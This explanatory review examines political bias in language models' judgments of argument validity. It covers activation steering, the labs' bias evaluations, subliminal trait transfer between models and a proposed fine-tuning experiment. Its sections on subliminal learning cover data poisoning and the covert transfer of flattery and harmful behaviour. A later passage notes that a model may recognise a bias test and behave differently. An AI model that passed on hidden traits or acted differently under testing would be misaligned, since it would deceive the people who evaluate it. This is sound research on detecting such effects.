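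In another of the four experiments, the arguments stayed the same and only the surrounding information changed, such as which party endorsed the policy and how divided the parties were. Most models' ratings of the arguments still varied considerably between conditions. The political context might have caused this, but so might chance, since each condition had only about 50 responses and the models were set to vary their answers.

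In these ratings, "strong" means effective or convincing rather than valid. The models' ratings also seem to have been only loosely related to their opinions. The correlation between ratings of the arguments and support for the policy was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other for people, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for the models. A model's ratings of argument strength may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will judge a policy, and vice versa.

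### A partisan direction inside a model

If political wording affects a model's output, something inside the model must represent it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for such a representation in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Its activations held more information about party than its answers did. A simple classifier trained on the activations in layer 18 of 32 scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

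The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations, much like the directions for validity and plausibility that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. Let h be the model's activation at layer 18 and ω the partisan direction, scaled to length one. Tam changed the activation in two ways:

removal: h − (h·ω)ω

steering: h + αω

Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies along the partisan direction. Steering pushes the activation toward Republican text when α is positive and toward Democratic text when it is negative. Each push was 15% to 30% of the activation's length.

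Tam tested steering on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. When the prompt was "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for fairer and more effective coverage, while steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The right-leaning text attributed that view to a Republican congressman, in a quotation for which Tam found no source. On the minimum wage, the model cited a left-leaning think tank when steered one way and a libertarian one when steered the other. Steering also changed which cities the model recommended moving to, but not which car it recommended buying.

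Steering did not always reverse the stance. On repealing Obamacare, the model argued against repeal whether it was pushed left or right, and changed only whom it cited. On enlarging the Supreme Court, it quoted Barack Obama against the idea after a push to the left and defended its legality after a push to the right. Tam describes the patterns through examples but doesn't count how many of the 150 sentences followed them. Tam also doesn't compare the results with random pushes of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was specific to this direction.

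Removing the direction made some answers neutral, such as a plain description of Bernie Sanders's career. Others kept a political lean. The answer on Medicare for All included the phrase "a step back for patient care", which sounds conservative, while the answer on repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests three explanations, which could all be true. The lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, there may be several partisan directions and the classifier found only one, or later layers may restore what the researcher removed at layer 18.

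Deleting a model's representation of political side might therefore not make it a fair judge of arguments, because enough might remain to affect a verdict. Tam's direction also reflects more than vocabulary. Republican and Democratic tweets differ in their topics, and some of the features that contributed most responded to subjects such as the IRS or voting rights. A direction for wording alone would have to come from texts that differ only in their political markers. Tam steered how the model continued sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same steering would make it call an invalid argument valid.

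### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, but neither company's published test measures how models judge an argument's validity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The versions differ in more than vocabulary. For example, one question about the border is why conservatives oppose immigrants, and another is about the costs of an open border, so the test is closer to changing a question's premises than to swapping its terms.

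A model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias scores were about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers most. OpenAI writes that a model's reasoning must stay neutral however a question is slanted, but none of the five faults is bad logic, so an answer that politely endorsed an invalid argument could avoid all of them.

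Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses, checking whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it mentions opposing views and whether it refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
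| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The requests in the test's "reasoning" category ask the model to argue for a position rather than check an argument it is given. The grader compares the depth of analysis and the strength of the evidence on the two sides. This could catch a model that argues carelessly for only one side, but it could also pass a model that argues equally badly for both.

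Graders can disagree about what even-handedness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked. Still, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while people agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, and that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's evaluations of bias and integrity. Acknowledging opposing perspectives is useful in policy discussions, but it doesn't affect whether an argument is valid.

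One of Anthropic's guidelines is that Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible, which could still affect its verdicts on arguments. If a model did this while writing out its reasoning, it would replace the political wording before reaching a verdict, much as the SemEval systems replaced words with letters. We can't tell from the even-handedness scores whether this happens.

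## Whether a political leaning can pass between models through unrelated data

In experiments on subliminal learning, a student model takes on a teacher model's trait from training data that doesn't mention the trait. A bias might therefore reach a model this way even after a developer had balanced the political wording, and it would leave no visible link in the data. If a model had instead learned from labeled arguments that one side's words go with correct answers, anyone with the data could find the link by counting.

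### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and later studies follow similar steps. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), they typically give the teacher five three-digit numbers and ask for up to ten more. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and they fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is the same model as the teacher but is never given the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favorite animal.

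Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 lists by different methods. One model named the cat in 87% of its answers, and another did so in 3%.

Training on numbers might change a model's favorite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher, so researchers also train control students on lists from a teacher without the instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that when the teacher had the instruction, the students' activations moved steadily during training in the same direction that the instruction moves the teacher's. In the control students, the cosine similarity with that direction stayed at about 0.1.

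According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the effect does not occur reliably for all biases, models and training choices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report Llama 3.1 student models that named the teacher's preferred animal almost every time.

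### The shared starting point

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this, since under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student in a direction aligned with the teacher if both started with the same weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition with small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students had moved.

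| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. The last column understates the difference because it leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls, most of which had a different starting point from their teacher. The strongest transfer between different models also tended to follow long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

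Tang and colleagues found that using identical models as teacher and student mattered less, and gave no consistent advantage, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word and not just from the words the teacher chose. Developers often use this kind of training to make small models from large ones.

### Why the numbers carry the trait

Nief and colleagues blame the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

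W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its size. When the teacher model favored wolves, students named the wolf 9% of the time before training. After training, they named it 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

The effect also depended on the instructions that accompanied the numbers. Students trained at rank 8 with a line introducing them as ChatGPT chose the wolf 98% of the time when the same line appeared in the test, but 1% of the time when the line introduced them as Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on LoRA settings and context.

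Feng and colleagues dispute the first half of that conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or size of training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred it strongly, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that any constraint on training favors simple changes to the model, and that a preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the teacher's lists than memorizing each one. Penalizing large weight changes had the same effect as a low rank. Their figures are best cases, because they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently. They also tested students under the same default instructions used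 in training, so the dependence on context may well be real.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers carry any meaning. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or the instruction might change the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, in which case a student could recover the preference from the numbers only if its own weights had the same connections. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which favors the accidental explanation. Accidental connections would also explain why the teacher and student need a shared starting point.

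Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that teachers with related traits tended to shift their numbers in similar ways, and that the pattern of transfer between groups of traits was broadly alike in five different models. If the connections between traits and numbers were entirely accidental, there would be no reason to expect a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions to produce similar lists. Accident probably explains a large part of the effect but not all of it.

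Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a single direction in its activations. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed over half of the trait-related behavior. The account also predicts which preferences will pass to the student. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up a preference for those whose direction could change the untrained model's answers, with a correlation of 0.75.

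The most general account is a statistical one, from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Let s be an instruction, p a request and r a response. Their hypothesis is that a model's log probabilities are roughly products of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the request and response together:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Subtracting the same expression without an instruction leaves the effect of the instruction:

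log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ [φ(s) − φ(none)] · ψ(p, r)

When this value is positive, the example points slightly toward the trait, whatever the example is about. A teacher with the instruction tends to write such examples because the instruction makes them more likely. Suppose the value averages 0.05 across examples, with a standard deviation of 1 (both figures are invented). You can then learn almost nothing from a single example. But over 10,000 independent examples, the total is about 500, and chance would typically move it by only about 100. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that fine-tuning then moves the model along the sum of the examples, so it behaves as if it had received the instruction.

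The hypothesis implies that ordinary data can have the same effect if someone selects the right examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs of better and worse answers from existing preference datasets and trained models on them. One selection made a model respond in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The selections also worked on models unrelated to the model used to select them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same effect for flattery and harmful behavior, with random selections from the data as a control.

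This account predicts transfer between models because it assumes that different models represent examples in much the same way, yet lists of numbers produce little transfer between unrelated models. A possible explanation is that ordinary text contains faint associations that most models share, while numbers mostly carry the quirks of one model. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question whether there is a common mechanism.

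### More than preferences

A one-line instruction can easily produce an animal preference, but a habit of misjudging arguments may be more complicated, so it matters whether complicated traits can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. They then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after removing everything about letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the original model's answers. When the researchers limited training to one part of the network in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

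The base model could already count letters a little, so the training might have brought out an existing ability. Syla and Li favor that explanation of subliminal effects in general. But Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network that turns four numbers into four others, a function that could not have appeared in pretraining. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. When a student was trained on the teacher's chosen words, its predictions explained none of the variation.

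These results also limit the single-direction account. A direction optimized for the random network did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. But on inputs between the whole numbers used in training, the direction explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

A third experiment is closer to the political case because the trait depends on a word in the prompt. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. A verdict that changes with whether an argument contains "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" would also depend on the prompt's wording. The French rule is simpler, though, because the student doesn't have to weigh the word against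 anything else.

A student may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with favorite colors, cities or animals and checked 30 possible answers for each. A teacher whose favorite color was emerald, for instance, raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. If all 30 answers had been equally likely to gain most, the figure would have been about 97%, so the teacher's favorite gained most more often than chance would predict. The gains were concentrated among related answers. By analogy, a teacher with a firm view on gun control might shift a student's views on other issues where people who share that view tend to agree, and a test of gun control alone could miss the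 shift.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 points to about 10. A general preference for the answer "valid" might pass in the same way, but it would not by itself produce a verdict shift.

### How a leaning could reach verdicts on arguments

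The student's verdicts will shift only if it treats the two sides differently. It could learn a rule that depends on wording, like the one about French. Or it could pick up a political leaning and then accept arguments for conclusions it finds believable, as the belief explanation predicts. The second possibility requires less subliminal learning, because only the leaning has to pass between models, and the content effect would then shift the verdicts. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026), a study of data poisoning, showed that a preference for a political figure such as Ronald Reagan can pass from one model to another.

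Neither possibility requires political words to predict correct answers in the training data. A developer might have a left-leaning model write 10,000 arguments about water charges and tenants, then balance them by adding a copy of each with the political term swapped. The swap changes only a word or two, so any faint traces the model left in the rest of the text appear in both copies. Asking the same model to rewrite each argument in the other vocabulary might not help either. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a trait can pass through faithful paraphrases even when their content opposes it.

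The risk should be greatest when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it come from the same base model, as when a developer uses a model to write training data for that model's next version. Arguments written by people or by an unrelated model should carry much less of this kind of signal. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, transfer grew with the number of different examples, so large datasets offer no protection.

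A model that only scores the data may also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model that favored cats picked the best and worst of each batch. Training on those choices made the student favor cats more, and training on the reversed choices made it favor them less. Results for other animals were less consistent. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge's scores as rewards, much as developers do, and detected transfer in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%.

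Both studies scored each text by the probability the judge assigned to it, but judges don't normally grade answers this way. If a judge were asked to assess an argument carefully, its bias might affect the scores less, or in a way that is easier to detect. Still, the results suggest that a reward model that favors left-leaning statements, as some of those discussed earlier did, could influence a student through its scores on texts with no political content.

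No published study seems to have tested whether a bias in judging validity can pass between models in any of these ways. As a rough guide, the letter-counting students acquired between a quarter and a half of their teachers' improvement. If a 20-point shift in verdicts passed in the same proportion, the student's shift would be about 5 to 10 points. That is close to the average shift of 6 points that Gubelmann and Karray measured without examples, so a subliminal bias of this size could be hard to distinguish from one that a model had picked up in pretraining.

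## How an experiment could separate the explanations

No published study seems to have tied political markers to valid arguments in training and then measured a model's verdicts on validity. Shuieh and colleagues planted nonpolitical cues, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured political lean rather than verdicts on validity, and Gubelmann and Karray didn't change the training. An experiment that combined these methods could test whether the word, writer or belief explanation best accounts for a shift in verdicts.

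### Training copies of one model

The experimenter would write 4,000 short arguments, half of them valid, about groups or things that have both a left-associated and a right-associated name. The experimenter would then train copies of one model to label these arguments "valid" or "invalid". The training arguments would differ between copies only in which names they used.

| Cue reliability | Valid, left-worded | Valid, right-worded | Invalid, left-worded | Invalid, right-worded |
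|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 1,400 | 600 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Both vocabularies are equally common in every row, so frequency can't explain a difference in results. The 50% row is the control, because the wording there carries no information about validity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a study on making models more politically even-handed, uses a similar control, attaching editorial labels such as "strong progressive" to answers at random.

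A few thousand examples should be enough to train a model to rely on a cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 4,038 restaurant reviews to teach a model that a mention of the ambiance means a positive review.

Each run above 50% also needs a mirror-image run, in which right-associated names go with valid arguments equally often. Comparing the two separates what the model learned from any lean it already had. Suppose the 70% run produces a shift of 26 points toward the left and its mirror image produces one of 14 points toward the right. If learning and the earlier lean add up, the model learned a shift of (26 + 14)/2 = 20 points and already had a lean of (26 − 14)/2 = 6 points toward the left. The 50% run should then also show a shift of about 6 points toward the left.

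GRASP, the method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed, could provide an independent check. It fine-tunes a model once and finds the strongest pattern in the resulting weight changes, described by two vectors u and v. It then trains the model again from the start, removing that pattern from every update g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

This method prevents new reliance on the pattern but leaves what the model already knew. In the researchers' test on financial advice from Reddit, it more than halved the model's drift to the right. In the example above, it should remove most of the 20 points and leave the 6. But the method assumes that every training example pushes the model toward the unwanted trait, and for a political cue that is true only in the 100% run.

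Further runs would use meaningless tags. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, added "xxxx" or "yyyy" to the end of texts so that the suffix matched the label 90% of the time. For this experiment, it would be better to replace the political adjective with a made-up one, as in "dorvic migrants", because the model could find both kinds of cue equally easily. These runs would show how strongly the model learns an arbitrary cue at each level of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew new random tags for each of their 20 runs, so that no single string's accidental associations could decide the result.

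The experiment would have seven political conditions and four with tags. With 20 runs per condition, it would require training 220 models, more than the 162 that Shuieh and colleagues trained.

### What each explanation predicts

The test would use new arguments, half of them valid, and present each one in both vocabularies. Some would contain names from the training data, and others would contain names from topics left out of training, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". The training should cover several topics, because a model that has seen only one pair of names is less likely to generalize. The policy questions of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cover ten topics, enough to train on six and hold back four.

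The conclusions would also vary. Some would be neutral, like the one about the water charge, and others would favor a political side, for example by stating that a group pays more, or less, in taxes than it receives in benefits. Both kinds would appear in both vocabularies. Bertolazzi and colleagues crossed validity with plausibility in a similar way, but they knew which of their conclusions were true. Here, each copy of the model would have to rate the political conclusions without the arguments, before and after training, to show which ones it believes.

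| Test | Word explanation | Writer explanation | Belief explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained names, water-charge conclusion | Shift grows with reliability | Shift grows with reliability | No shift |
| Unseen names from the same side, water-charge conclusion | No shift | Shift, probably smaller | No shift |
| Neutral names, political conclusion | No shift | Possible shift, because the conclusion hints at the writer | Shift toward conclusions the model believes |
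| Mirror-image training | Learned shift reverses | Learned shift reverses | Shift stays the same |
| A note that the names were chosen at random | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift stays the same |

In the last row, a note would state that an exam board wrote the argument and chose the names at random. The choice of name would then reveal nothing about the writer, but the name would still appear in the argument. This test works only if the model takes the note into account, which it may not do. Reasoning models have followed a source's predictions even when told in their instructions that the source was no more accurate than chance.

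The toy model of cue learning gives a rough idea of the verdict shifts to expect. A judge with d = 2 would show a shift of about 20 points in the 70% run and 52 points in the 90% run. In the 100% run, its verdicts would depend only on the marker. Gubelmann and Karray found an average shift of 4 points with 32 examples, which the same judge would show if it treated the marker as about 54% reliable. The marker would then add λ = 0.16 to the log odds, giving a shift of Φ(1 + λ/2) − Φ(1 − λ/2) = 0.039.

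The speed of learning could also help separate the explanations. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on truthful answers, 20% of the data worked as well as 80%. They had expected a small amount to be enough if the training mainly brought out a truthful persona that the model already had. If political names shifted verdicts after a few hundred arguments and tags only after thousands, the model would probably be drawing on something it already associated with the names. It might have associated them with a kind of writer, but it might also have associated them with correctness.

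### Results that would leave the explanations tied

A shift that spreads to unseen names would favor the writer explanation, but a broader version of the word explanation could also account for it. The model might have learned that left-sounding words go with "valid" without learning anything about who uses them. An experiment could test this by giving information about the writer separately from the argument. If a note that the writer campaigned for a left-wing party shifted the verdict on an argument with neutral names, a learned link between vocabulary and "valid" would be very unlikely to be the cause.

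How far a habit spreads also depends on the instructions used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 instructions. Habits spread more widely to other instructions when the training instruction left the model close to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. In Qwen3-4B, distance from the default persona correlated with narrowness of spread at 0.72. A habit might therefore spread widely because it was trained under an ordinary instruction. The experimenter should use the same instruction in all runs and test a few others separately.

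If the shift appears only with the names used in training, the simplest explanation is that the model learned to respond to those particular words. But the model might not know which side uses the unseen names. Asking it wouldn't fully test this, because Tam found that a model's activations can hold much more information about party than its answers do. A small classifier trained on the activations would be a better test.

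The 100% run provides little evidence on its own. Wording always predicts validity in its training data, so a model can label every left-worded argument "valid" without making a mistake. The 70% and 90% runs are more informative because their training sometimes penalizes the model for doing so.

Training could also change which conclusions the model rates as believable. If copies trained with left-worded valid arguments began to rate left-leaning conclusions as more believable, their verdicts on arguments for those conclusions would shift because of both the wording and the change in believability. The water-charge arguments would still show whether the names affect verdicts on their own.

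Finally, the model's verdicts might not shift in any political run. If the tags did shift verdicts, the model can learn such cues but didn't learn the political one, perhaps because earlier training had taught it to treat both sides alike. If the tags had no effect either, the arguments were probably too easy or the training too short, and we could conclude little about politics from the experiment.

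If other results fit the word and writer explanations equally well, a method from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) might help decide between them. That study also trained a model on data that linked ambiance to positive reviews, but included an instruction to rely on the link. When tested without the instruction, the model relied on the link much less than a model trained without it. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. An experimenter could therefore train some copies of a model with an instruction to trust certain words and others with an instruction to trust left-wing writers. The instruction that prevented more of the shift would better describe what the model learns without either instruction. The two descriptions overlap, though, so the difference might be small.

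### How many arguments and training runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

independent arguments. For accuracies of 86.5% and 83.5%, this gives about 2,200. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the same kind of approximation. Crossing validity, wording and plausibility makes eight cells, so a test that could detect a 3-point difference between any two of them would need nearly 18,000 arguments. A verdict shift combines valid and invalid arguments, so half as many per cell are enough to detect a shift of 3 points.

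Matched pairs reduce the number further, because a hard argument is hard in both wordings. If q is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (q − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a 3-point shift takes about 860 pairs if 10% of pairs get different verdicts, and about 430 if 5% do. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a dataset of 960 syllogisms balanced across validity and plausibility. A political dataset of 960 arguments, each written in both vocabularies, could detect a 2.8-point shift if 10% of pairs got different verdicts.

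*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) includes an example of a similar paired test, which it says needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The example mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. With the stated correlation of 0.5 between scores, the variance is 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

All these figures assume that the arguments are independent. But a model tends to get arguments built from the same template right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error. A test would then need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. An experiment on arguments could likewise resample each argument with all its versions. Using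 many argument forms would help more than putting new nouns into a few forms.

More test arguments can't make up for too few training runs, because two copies trained on the same data in a different order may end up with different shifts. If the shift typically varied by 3 points from run to run, detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions would take about 16 runs per condition, however many arguments the test included. The 20 suggested above would then be enough.

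When the model answers directly, the experimenter can also record the probability it gives to "valid". As Miller points out, this removes the randomness of drawing a single answer. It would also reveal a drop from 95% to 70% that would usually leave the verdict unchanged.

### What could distort the result

To guard against names that differ in meaning, the experimenter should leave out pairs in which one name adds a claim, such as "unprovoked invasion", and ask people from both political sides whether the two arguments in each pair have the same logic. Elbouanani and colleagues had five people label samples of their debate material, and annotators also checked whether rewritten messages kept the original argument. The mirror-image runs also give some protection, because a difference in meaning should push verdicts the same way in both runs, so it would count toward the earlier lean rather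 than the learned shift.

Labels from a biased model could spoil the control. The model in the first section's invented example called 60% of left-worded and 40% of right-worded arguments valid. If it labeled the arguments for the 50% run, wording would predict its labels 60% of the time. A toy judge with d = 2 that learned from those labels would show a shift of about 10 points, even though the experimenter had balanced the wording. A labeling model trained for truthfulness might not help, since the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements leaned left. The safest solution is to have a program build each argument from a known form, as Shaikh and colleagues did for their syllogisms. This also keeps a related model from passing on its traits through the text.

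Refusals can be mistaken for bias. Some of the smaller models that Gubelmann and Karray tested refused to judge arguments on the grounds that they were AI assistants. The researchers discarded answers without a usable verdict, which made up close to 30% of the total in one German test. Refusals can also depend on the instructions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), several models refused to take a position on policies when asked to answer "as an LLM" rather than as a voter.

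Suppose a model refuses 2% of left-worded and 10% of right-worded arguments, and calls half of the rest valid in each vocabulary. Counting refusals as "not valid" gives 49% and 45%, a 4-point shift with no difference in judgment. Discarding refusals removes the shift in this example, but it would create one if the model mostly refused invalid arguments in one vocabulary. It would be better to report refusals separately and check how much the result depends on how they are counted. Copies trained to answer with one of two labels should rarely refuse, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with the original model.

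A model might also recognize a test of political bias and judge more carefully than usual. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use this sensitivity. Its hypothesis is that a model trained with labels for political slant will be more even-handed when its instructions contain the label "UNBIASED". To make the test less obvious, the experimenter could show only one version of an argument per conversation, mix in many nonpolitical arguments, and present some as student essays to grade. If the shift is larger in the essays than in plain test questions, recognition may be hiding part of it in the test questions, although the difference could also arise because essays are harder to judge.

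The result may also depend on how much of the model the training changes. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of models that predict who is susceptible to misinformation, removed shortcut features from test examples and counted how often the predicted label changed. On one test, the label changed in 11% of cases for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model and never for one in which only the output layer had been trained. This count includes changes in either direction, so it can be high even when equal numbers of changes toward each political side leave the verdict shift at zero.

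The hardest problem is that fine-tuning may not resemble pretraining, where any real link between vocabulary and correctness would probably arise. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, the correlation between OLMo 3's stance and its training data was already 0.91 before fine-tuning and rose only to 0.96 afterward. In pretraining, arguments rarely come with a label, and the few that do are scattered among a huge amount of other text.

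Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their tags still had a weak effect in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. In their main set-up, the effect weakened as the batch size (the number of examples per update) grew, and it practically disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the data. Pretraining uses very large batches, so a fine-tuning experiment could overstate the effect in pretraining. But the model also learned less in general with larger batches, which makes this result hard to interpret.

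An intermediate experiment could put the cue into ordinary prose. An experimenter could make two versions of a large collection of debates in which replies point out bad arguments. The versions would differ only in which political vocabulary the bad arguments use. Elbouanani and colleagues similarly used two versions of the same 52,304 encyclopedia articles. Training a small model from scratch on the debates would be closer still to pretraining, but the model might be too weak to judge arguments at all.
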